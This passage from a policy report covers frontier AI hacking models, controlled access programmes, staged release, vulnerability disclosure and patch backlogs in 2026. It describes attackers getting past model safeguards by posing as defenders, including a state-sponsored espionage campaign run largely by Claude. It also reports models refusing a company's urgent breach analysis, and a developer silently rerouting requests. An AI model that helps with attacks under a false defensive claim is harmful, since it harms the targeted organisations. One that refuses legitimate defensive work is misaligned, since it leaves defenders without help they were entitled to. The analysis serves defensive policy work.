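Labs could collect some of this data by recording when each early user received a model and when that user's patches went into service. But labs shouldn't be the only ones to judge the results, because controlled access protects a lab's subscription revenue whether or not it delays any attacker, and releasing open weights can win a company market share while other people suffer the misuse.

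### When the lab has not built the model yet

Commey studies a finished model, so his results don't directly apply to a pact that slows training. Such a pact also keeps the model from selected defenders, and its effect then depends on whether adversaries would get the capability from the lab that slowed down or from someone else.

If a lab finishes a model late and then gives it to defenders with no deadline, adversaries who depend entirely on the lab's work can't begin looking for a substitute until the lab finishes, while those with independent sources can find one during the delay. Extending Commey's formula with μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 2.18 gives the following chances that defenders deploy first.

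| Share of adversaries' routes that don't depend on the lab | No delay | Six-week delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Half | 53% | 47% | 41% |
| All | 53% | 42% | 31% |

In the first row, the contest starts later but the odds don't change. In the other rows, defenders lose part of their head start, as in the earlier example of a US company that finishes its model three months late. The table doesn't include any preparation defenders could do with existing tools during the delay. That preparation would have to make up for the drop in their odds.

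Landolt and colleagues consider an "embargo", in which neither attackers nor defenders get the new model. In their calculations, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos made attacks about a quarter more frequent but hardly changed defenders' overall losses. An embargo avoids that increase in attacks, but makes little difference to defenders' losses if both sides would otherwise get the model at the same time. If the lab could give the model to defenders first, an embargo denies them that lead.

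A slowdown can still be valuable if people already know what is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner defines the "adaptation buffer" as the time society has to prepare between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She thinks a permanent ban on spreading a fixed capability would fail because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, but she supports limited delays and better forecasts because both lengthen the buffer. Slower training could lengthen it too, if it also delayed publicly available equivalents and began after the forecast was clear enough for defenders to act on.

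### The older debate about publishing research

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, including that malicious actors could easily build their own version, and two master's students published a replica to prove it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the critics had relied too heavily on the comparison with software security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch can be written within weeks, removes the flaw completely, and can be installed over the internet. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and no software patch can change people's habit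 of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

A model that finds software flaws falls between these cases. Publishing it is safer than publishing a voice-cloning model, because each flaw it finds may have a good patch. But it is riskier than reporting a single flaw, which shows the maintainer exactly what to fix. Attackers can use a published model to look for flaws in thousands of programs whose maintainers may never run it.

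Shevlane and Dafoe also anticipated Commey's three groups. They argued that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves. A state agency may be above this zone, and a person who can't follow a research paper is below it. Ready-made code and tools extend the zone to less skilled people, so publishing an easy-to-use agent creates more opportunistic attackers than publishing the research behind it.

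Commey counts a competitor's likely release as one of the routes in λ_S, but Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to disregard the possibility that someone else might soon publish the same work and to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Commey's approach suits a lab acting alone. Members of a pact decide together whether those other releases happen, so the older question suits them.

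How much pact members gain depends on how many of the adversaries' routes they control. If half of λ_S comes from models that members would otherwise release, and they all hold back, the average wait doubles from 5.5 months to 11, and an unlimited defender window's chance of success rises from 53% to 70%. If only a tenth comes from members, the wait grows to 6.1 months and the chance of success to 56%. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that haven't joined any such agreement, so the smaller gain may be more realistic, unless those companies depend heavily on distilling the members' models.

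## Access controls and staged release

A developer can host a finished model and let different users do different things with it, instead of withholding it from everyone or publishing its weights. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both did this with their strongest hacking models, and for a few weeks the US government overruled Anthropic on who could have access.

### How a host controls access

A model's host can ask new users for proof of identity, from a payment card up to official documents and an employer's approval. A classifier blocks any request or answer that it scores as too dangerous. Staff can use the host's records to find attacks spread over many requests and close the accounts responsible. The host can also give vetted users a version of the model with fewer blocks.

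Vetting is useful because most of a classifier's blocks can be errors when attackers are rare. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 from attackers and 4,995 from legitimate users, so about 98% of the blocks are errors. Loosening the classifier for everyone would reduce these errors but let more attackers through. If the host can identify a group with hardly any attackers, it can loosen the classifier for that group alone.

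OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between access levels with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model with trusted access built a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it, but refused to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for a smaller group of vetted users, wrote a program for attacking live targets and tested it by breaking into the vulnerable test server. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and doesn't expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

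### Anthropic's Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it chose. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, these were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws and to test their own defences. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million they got back.

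Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The US government reportedly fought a plan to add 70 organisations, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless added about 150, in more than 15 countries, after working with the government and others for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet its security requirements first, and for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers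 and maintainers would eventually need such tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about 0.1% of that number.

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5, whose classifiers block dual-use security work, went to the general public, and Mythos 5 went to vetted users. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such capabilities. It accepted less precision for Fable 5. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the classifiers might block some legitimate work too.

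Liu, who applied for the vetted version, reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the later pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. This saves Anthropic from training two models, but makes the classifiers more important. When Mythos Preview was the only model of its kind, an attacker had to get into a partner's account to use it. Once the public version had the same abilities, an attacker could get much of what vetted users had by getting around its classifiers.

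Anthropic has since tried to give more people the benefits of Mythos without letting them prompt it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan code they own since August. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, and can't ask the model to write an exploit. The company was also working with security firms to build Mythos into their products in the same way. This should stop casual misuse, but a detailed description of a flaw could also help someone write an exploit. A dishonest customer could submit open-source code that thousands of other organisations run.

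In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which security professionals apply to join, into three tiers. It moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI relies more on applications. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals over 18, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is for approved businesses, with a few exceptions. Applicants describe the defensive work they want to do, and OpenAI considers their identity, the risks and how much they could strengthen security more widely. Buying a subscription doesn't guarantee approval.

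The table shows who gets fewer refusals on which models, as of late November.

| Model | General public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
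| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The public can use GPT-6 Astra, but only organisations with Red approval and their staff get fewer refusals when using it for security work. GPT-6 Cyber has stricter terms. OpenAI checks an organisation's security arrangements before turning the model on, and accepts API requests only from approved IP addresses.

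Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. OpenAI can't easily check whether a user has permission to test someone else's network. In May it said it would broaden access as it became more confident about who was using its models, what they were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

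### Reported results

Most of the evidence that these programmes work comes from their participants. Anthropic wrote in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of high or critical severity, and thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic reports no outside check of these counts.

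Anthropic used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and had outsiders check some of the results. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May, six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,094 were as serious as claimed, 493 were real but less serious, and 165 weren't valid. At that rate, the full 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

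That estimate assumes the unreviewed flaws were like the reviewed ones, and it would be too high if the reviewers had started with the clearest cases. Still, a 91% rate of real flaws is impressive, and much better than the small models' rate when Fort showed them patched code. The review can't show how many flaws Mythos missed. It also can't show whether the search made anyone safer, since maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

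OpenAI's May announcement gives no comparable numbers, so readers can't tell from it whether Daybreak or Glasswing has protected more software. OpenAI says early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had tested critical systems and confirmed serious vulnerabilities, and promises a technical account later.

### From 264 days to 11

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2. It published the smallest version in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI spaced out the releases so that it and outside researchers would have time to look for misuse of each version, test how convincing its text was and build software to detect that text. It could have stopped at any stage if the results had been bad. But two students published a replica in August, so the delay didn't keep the capability entirely out of reach.

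Later developers often didn't wait. Commey reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came out as open weights on the day they were announced. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. A test like this can replace some of the waiting, but it can only cover the misuse that the testers think of.

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it had set the date for releasing the weights when it launched the model, and Commey records no safety purpose for the wait. The British and American government testers published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule four days later. The wait gave others a little time to examine the model, but it worked more like a launch timetable than a trial to decide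 whether to release the weights.

Anthropic waited 63 days between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5 so that its partners could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, and because it needed time to build classifiers. In a formal model, the value of such a head start depends mostly on how fast the defenders work. Anthropic could still reverse the last stage of the release, unlike OpenAI in 2019 or Moonshot, because the weights stayed on computers it controlled.

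These few cases don't prove that waits in general are getting shorter. Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and the day a particular kind of user can run it. A small hospital, for example, may not be able to run Kimi K3 for years.

### The vendor breach

Glasswing's controls failed early. Just Security reports that by mid-May at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Just Security doesn't name the group or the vendor, or describe what the group did with the model, so the breach's severity is hard to judge. A theft of the weights would have been worse, but the group could have kept any exploits it had already produced.

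Every new participant or vendor gives attackers another way in. If each of 50 organisations had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 22%. With 200 organisations, it would be 63%. Wider access protects more software but also makes an attacker more likely to get the model, so the host has to demand better security from members as the programme grows.

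### The refusals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face encountered a different failure in July. Commercial hosted models refused to help it analyse the break-in, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This also kept sensitive evidence away from outside providers, which might have been a good reason to run a model locally even without the refusals.

Hugging Face said the models refused because their safeguards treated its evidence as an attack, but it didn't say which companies had made them. The Australian magazine Information Age nevertheless named OpenAI and Anthropic.

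The incident is good evidence that safeguards can block urgent defensive work, and that an open-weight model can be a useful backup. OpenAI had been running the attacking models with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that safeguards fail to stop attackers. Publishing the models' weights wouldn't have prevented the break-in. Nobody gave the same evidence to several models under the same conditions, so we don't know how much GLM-5.2 contributed or whether a vetted account with a commercial provider would have worked.

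Hugging Face recommended that companies keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models reject, but it didn't ask the providers to remove their safeguards. Commey proposes an emergency mode that a provider could turn on for a known responder working on a particular incident. It would include isolated workspaces, records that are hard to alter and a review afterwards. The provider would have to set this up in advance, because an attacker who had stolen a responder's account could ask for it too.

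### Judging the request instead of the person

A classifier can mistake defensive work for an attack, and attackers can get a model's help by posing as defenders. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing and got it to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* how much models rely on what users say about themselves. They asked three frontier models twice to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the logs, changing only the introduction. All three models refused the request with the incriminating introduction and complied with the other, so a malicious user only has to leave that introduction out.

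Refusing everything to do with exploits would avoid this inconsistency, but it would block many defenders too. Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content of each request by five properties:

1. How much of an attack the answer would complete.
2. How much harm that attack could do.
3. How much expertise the answer supplies.
4. How much the answer could improve someone's security.
5. How often legitimate users ask for such things.

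Their examples for the first property start from a single request and extend it.

| Request | How much of an attack it completes |
|---|---|
| Scan this code for syntax errors | None |
| Scan it for common security flaws | A small part |
| Also write an exploit for any flaw found | The main technical work |
| Also find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them | Nearly all of it |

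All but the first of these are about the same topic, so a rule based on topic would treat them alike. The other properties can separate requests that complete equal shares of an attack. For example, experts rated making software start automatically on a Windows computer as common, simple and fairly easy to detect. They rated doing this on a type of Cisco network device as unusual, requiring expert knowledge and more likely to help an intruder stay hidden.

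A developer still has to decide which requests to allow. The strictest policy in the paper allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would exclude even the Windows request, because the experts rated its defensive benefit as negligible. More permissive policies use all five properties, and a developer could apply a looser policy to users it has vetted.

Linder and colleagues had experts rate the requests by hand, and the experts sometimes disagreed. A host would need a classifier to rate millions of requests, and users would try to fool it. Rating requests separately also misses an attack that someone has split into small, innocent-looking steps, as the espionage group did, so the host still has to monitor whole accounts. The approach might have helped Hugging Face, though, since explaining an attack that has already happened contributes little to a new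 one.

### Government limits on access

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could override a company's choice of users. CyberScoop describes the executive order of 2 June as scaled back, but the government went much further ten days later. In response to the Fable jailbreak, the Commerce Department issued a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, even one living in the US, could use Fable or Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone.

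According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. The US had previously controlled chip exports, and foreigners' remote use of American software hadn't generally counted as an export. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, which was otherwise available only to approved American institutions. International users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days without it, with tighter safeguards.

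The order cut off allied defenders without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no contractual remedy, and that some businesses' automated work stopped halfway through. As written, the order also covered the foreign organisations that had joined Glasswing ten days earlier. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

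The suspension kept a jailbroken model away from attackers while Anthropic improved its safeguards, but it couldn't affect GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published the same month. An allied hospital could lose Fable 5 while an attacker kept using an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger to allies is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings that a hospital can fix without a frontier model.

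They expect the episode to make allies look for alternatives, as American control of GPS did. Until 2000 the US deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so many will hedge with open-weight models, and the best of those are Chinese. China could stop publishing them, though it couldn't take back copies already downloaded.

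Other restrictions may follow. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. Such a right could keep a strong model from a hostile state, but it would also make the defences of foreign banks and hospitals depend on their countries' relations with the United States.

### When a substitute is already available

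None of these controls apply to a copy of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 on someone's own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it for another purpose. The controls deny an attacker with such a copy only the capabilities that the copy lacks, which in July included taking full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine.

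The controls matter more against careless attackers. Most of the criminals whose records have come to light used hosted models, and some got past the safeguards simply by claiming to have permission. If that stops working, they have to pass an identity check, steal a vetted user's account or set up their own model. Each of these is possible, but a careless attacker may well give up instead.

The controls can also leave vetted defenders better equipped than the public, including attackers. An organisation approved for Mythos or Daybreak Red can use a stronger model than any attacker can download, with few refusals. A defender without approval has to choose between a strong model that may refuse and a weaker one that is expensive to run. An independent researcher approved for Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol, and so falls further behind with each release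 unless OpenAI extends the tier. Scans that return only results could reduce this gap if they became available to people outside large companies.

How long the advantage lasts depends on developers outside these programmes. Özcan and colleagues would let companies publish weights only after showing that the model's risks are manageable, but they note that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). If one of them publishes its model's weights, the only advantage Glasswing's partners will still have over attackers who can run the model is the flaws they have already fixed.

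## Disclosure rules and the speed of patching

When Anthropic's or OpenAI's partners find a flaw, attackers can still use it until people install the fix. A model can find the flaw in minutes, but the repair often takes months because several people have to act in turn.

### From a private report to an installed patch

A researcher might notice that the web server's programmer forgot to check the length of a user name. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maintainer privately and keeps quiet until there is a fix or an agreed deadline passes. The maintainer runs the researcher's input, sees the crash and decides whether an outsider could exploit it. Adding the missing check takes one line, but the maintainer also has to test that it breaks nothing and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Then they publish a new version, usually with an entry in CVE, the public numbered list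 of known vulnerabilities.

The fix doesn't protect anyone until it is installed. Other companies may have built the server into their own products, and each has to add the fix and publish its own update. Administrators then have to test and install that update. According to Just Security, they have for years installed patches weeks to months after release.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites, show how little time there may be to patch. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that the maintainers announced on 20 October 2026 that a patch was coming and released it the next day. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the public announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions. CISA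 gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the patch.

However, the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP*. An attacker had to adapt the published exploit code to each target's PHP version, application and supporting software. Agencies also had to find PHP before they could update it, because it is often hidden inside other products. Nothing in either report suggests that AI found these flaws.

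### How long to keep a flaw secret

Most researchers give the maintainer 90 days and then publish, whether or not there is a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, did much to establish this deadline. If a patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team gives the maintainer only seven days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120.

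The extra 30 days exist because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. In an open-source project, they may see the change before the finished version is released. AI makes it faster to compare the old and new versions, which is a stronger argument for installing patches sooner than for withholding the details afterwards.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), the economists Arora, Telang and Xu worked out how long a software flaw should be kept secret. Software companies pay for a fast fix but bear only part of their customers' losses from an attack, so they typically take longer to release a patch than is best for society. The threat of publication makes them work faster. Publishing immediately would expose every customer before a patch existed, and permanent secrecy would remove the pressure to write one, so the best deadline usually lies in between.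 The economists also found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

A simplified version shows how AI changes the answer. Suppose a fix that takes T days costs c/T, because haste is expensive. Attackers have a small chance λ per day of finding the flaw themselves, and then do harm h per day until the fix. The expected total cost is about

c/T + hλT²/2,

which is lowest when

T = (c/(hλ))^(1/3).

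A company that bears only an eighth of the harm will take twice as long as it should to fix a flaw. If AI makes attackers eight times as likely to find the flaw, the ideal time halves. But if a flood of reports makes each fast fix eight times as expensive, the ideal time doubles. If both happen, the best deadline stays the same, but the total cost is eight times as high. So we can't tell from AI discovery alone whether 90 days is too long or too short.

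### More reports, found by more people

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report by more than 100 contributors, that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They make faster patching a research priority.

Many of the early vulnerability reports were junk. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said in July 2025 that only about 5% of the reports the project had received that year described real vulnerabilities. Curl later stopped paying for reports and stopped accepting them through the platform HackerOne, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The volunteers who maintain open-source projects have less time to sort through reports than Microsoft or Google does.

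AI could filter the reports, but Bachmeyer (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, objects that a filter may discard a real flaw, which then stays unfixed. The model doing the filtering may also be the one that invented the false report. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thought by August that organisations had become much better at telling real findings from nonsense. If he is right, writing fixes is now a bigger problem than sorting reports.

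AI also makes it more likely that several people find the same flaw. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them per year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a flaw while it is kept secret for 90 days is about 1.4%. If the average wait for a second discovery fell to six months, the chance would be 39%.

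Nobody has measured well how often different people now find the same flaw, but maintainers already behave as if it were common. One maintainer on the list was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports secret. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, said that developers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree. Secrecy also slows the repair, because fewer people can discuss and test the fix. Bachmeyer suggests that maintainers give up secrecy and hurry the fix when they receive duplicate reports.

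That advice suits flaws that a public tool can find. Secrecy makes more sense for a flaw that only Mythos can find, because fewer people could discover it independently. That advantage ends when an open-weight model catches up. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, expected other AI users to find many of the same flaws before Anthropic had worked through more than 21,000 possible ones. It worried about how many of those flaws attackers would exploit first.

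Attackers also need less time to turn a flaw into an attack. The security company Mandiant found that exploits arrived an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018–19 and five days after it in 2023. In March 2026, it found that they arrived an average of seven days before the patch, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The decline began before AI models could write exploits well, so AI can't explain all of it.

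### What became of the flaws Claude found

Anthropic publishes the best running count of AI-found flaws. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) covers open-source programs and any closed-source ones the company has permission to examine. The outside security firms that check the findings also notify the maintainers, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

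eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that by 22 May, people had confirmed 1,726 of the 23,019 possible flaws Claude had found. The next table compares the May figures with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to the mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
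|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 new reports a week and fixed about 23. The number of flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

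Some of those reports were only days old in November, so the 12% understates how many will eventually get a patch. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws had no known patch more than five months later. Maintainers may have fixed some without telling Anthropic, and may reasonably leave minor flaws for later. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic also warned that users may not have installed the patches that maintainers released.

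Some reports were wrong. About five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger. It found more entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed, so it doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the reviewed findings were real. A duplicate can still be a real flaw, so the ledger doesn't refute the claim. But the rate was lower for curl, where three of five findings were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability.

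In June, Schneier (2026) thought something about the figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* was "fishy", because Anthropic had found so many flaws and maintainers had patched so few. He also objected that the company would not release the details. Some of the secrecy was unavoidable while the flaws were unfixed. Anthropic now publishes flaws as they reach their disclosure deadlines, which lets outsiders check more of its claims.

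### Gold Eagle and Patch the Planet

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to deal with the flood of software flaws, on 14 July under the executive order of 2 June. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with companies that choose to take part. An official told CNN's Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that it would keep participants from duplicating work to find and fix the same flaws, and that a team of government and industry engineers would decide which to fix first and help fix them.

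Reports enter Gold Eagle through VINCE, a system run by CERT/CC. At launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws from many industries, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear. One early participant, WaterISAC, shares security information among water utilities and planned to pass on what it learned (WaterISAC, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*).

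Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, thinks a clearinghouse could help a lot by checking reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers. But she told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts. Without them, reports could wait weeks or months. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* she adds that no central ranking of patches can always be right for a hospital, a bank and a government agency alike.

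She also points out that a large store of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target, since an intruder could steal from one database what would otherwise require breaking into a thousand projects. This is a strong reason to keep the technical details with the maintainers where possible and share only what others need to prepare.

Like Gold Eagle, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat coordinate the handling of flaws or supply fixes. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement such efforts, according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress tasked with warning about vulnerabilities and the administration has since cut back. Legal protection for companies that share information was also uncertain. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE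 Takes Flight* (2026) noted that Congress had authorised it only until 30 September.

OpenAI announced its own effort, Patch the Planet, in June. Uren reported that it works with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software. The announcement came before any results. The most useful results to publish would be how many fixes maintainers accepted and how long users took to install them, since another count of flaws would be a poor measure of protection.

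### Reporting flaws to governments

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. A company must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

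The duty covers only attacks that have already begun, so a company that finds 1,000 unexploited flaws in its products with an AI model doesn't have to report any of them. This keeps the EU from collecting a huge list of unfixed flaws, but the new rule won't speed up most repairs. Duties that begin in December 2027 may do more, since manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt.

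Since September 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, whether or not attackers have exploited them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before it is patched, and may not share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. In 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division after an engineer there reported a severe flaw in the free program Log4j to its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

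Under a 90-day deadline, the Chinese government could therefore know of a flaw for 88 days before the public does. Atlantic Council researchers found in 2023 that reported flaws also reached bodies connected with China's intelligence service. That doesn't prove the government used any particular flaw, and the US government also keeps some of the flaws it finds for its own operations. But the rule makes AI discovery in China more useful to the state, because companies must report every additional flaw they find in their products to the ministry before most defenders hear of it.

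### Publishing what a model can do

Developers also disclose what their models can do, usually in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. Defenders can use this information to decide what to fix first. When British and American testers reported that Kimi K3 could take over a weakly defended network but not Chrome's JavaScript engine, small companies had an urgent reason to close their exposed services, while Chrome's developers had a little more time.

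Government tests are especially useful because a developer's warning about its own model also advertises the model. Just Security notes that the UK's AISI independently judged Mythos's hacking ability to be a "step up" from other frontier models. A bank that distrusted Anthropic could still act on AISI's finding.

A reader still needs to know whether safeguards were on during the test. A score achieved with them off shows what a thief could do with the weights, but is weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. According to a passage in the Mythos system card that the Stimson Center highlights, harm becomes more likely as more people use a model, even if each use carries little risk. If safeguards stop 99.9% of malicious requests, 1,000 out of every million still get through.

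Developers should also tell users when safeguards change the answer. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it routed risky security requests to the older Opus 4.8 and told the user. At first it also rerouted requests it suspected of distillation, but without telling anyone. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made that switch visible two days after the release. If it had hidden the switch for security requests, a maintainer might have concluded that Fable had found nothing wrong with a program it had never examined.

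Scores do little for attackers except show them which model to try. Attackers gain more from working prompts, the software that directs the model, steps in an exploit, or the wording that got past a safeguard. The name of an unpatched program can also help, since it narrows the search. Some findings are harder to classify, such as CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit. The report showed criminals which model would comply, but they could have learned that by asking the model, and defenders had more to gain from the finding.

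A developer can make secret results easier to check later by publishing a cryptographic hash of each report, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the contents. After the patch, the developer publishes the report, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. This would answer part of Schneier's complaint, since the developer couldn't quietly rewrite its findings, but it wouldn't show that the unpublished findings were correct.

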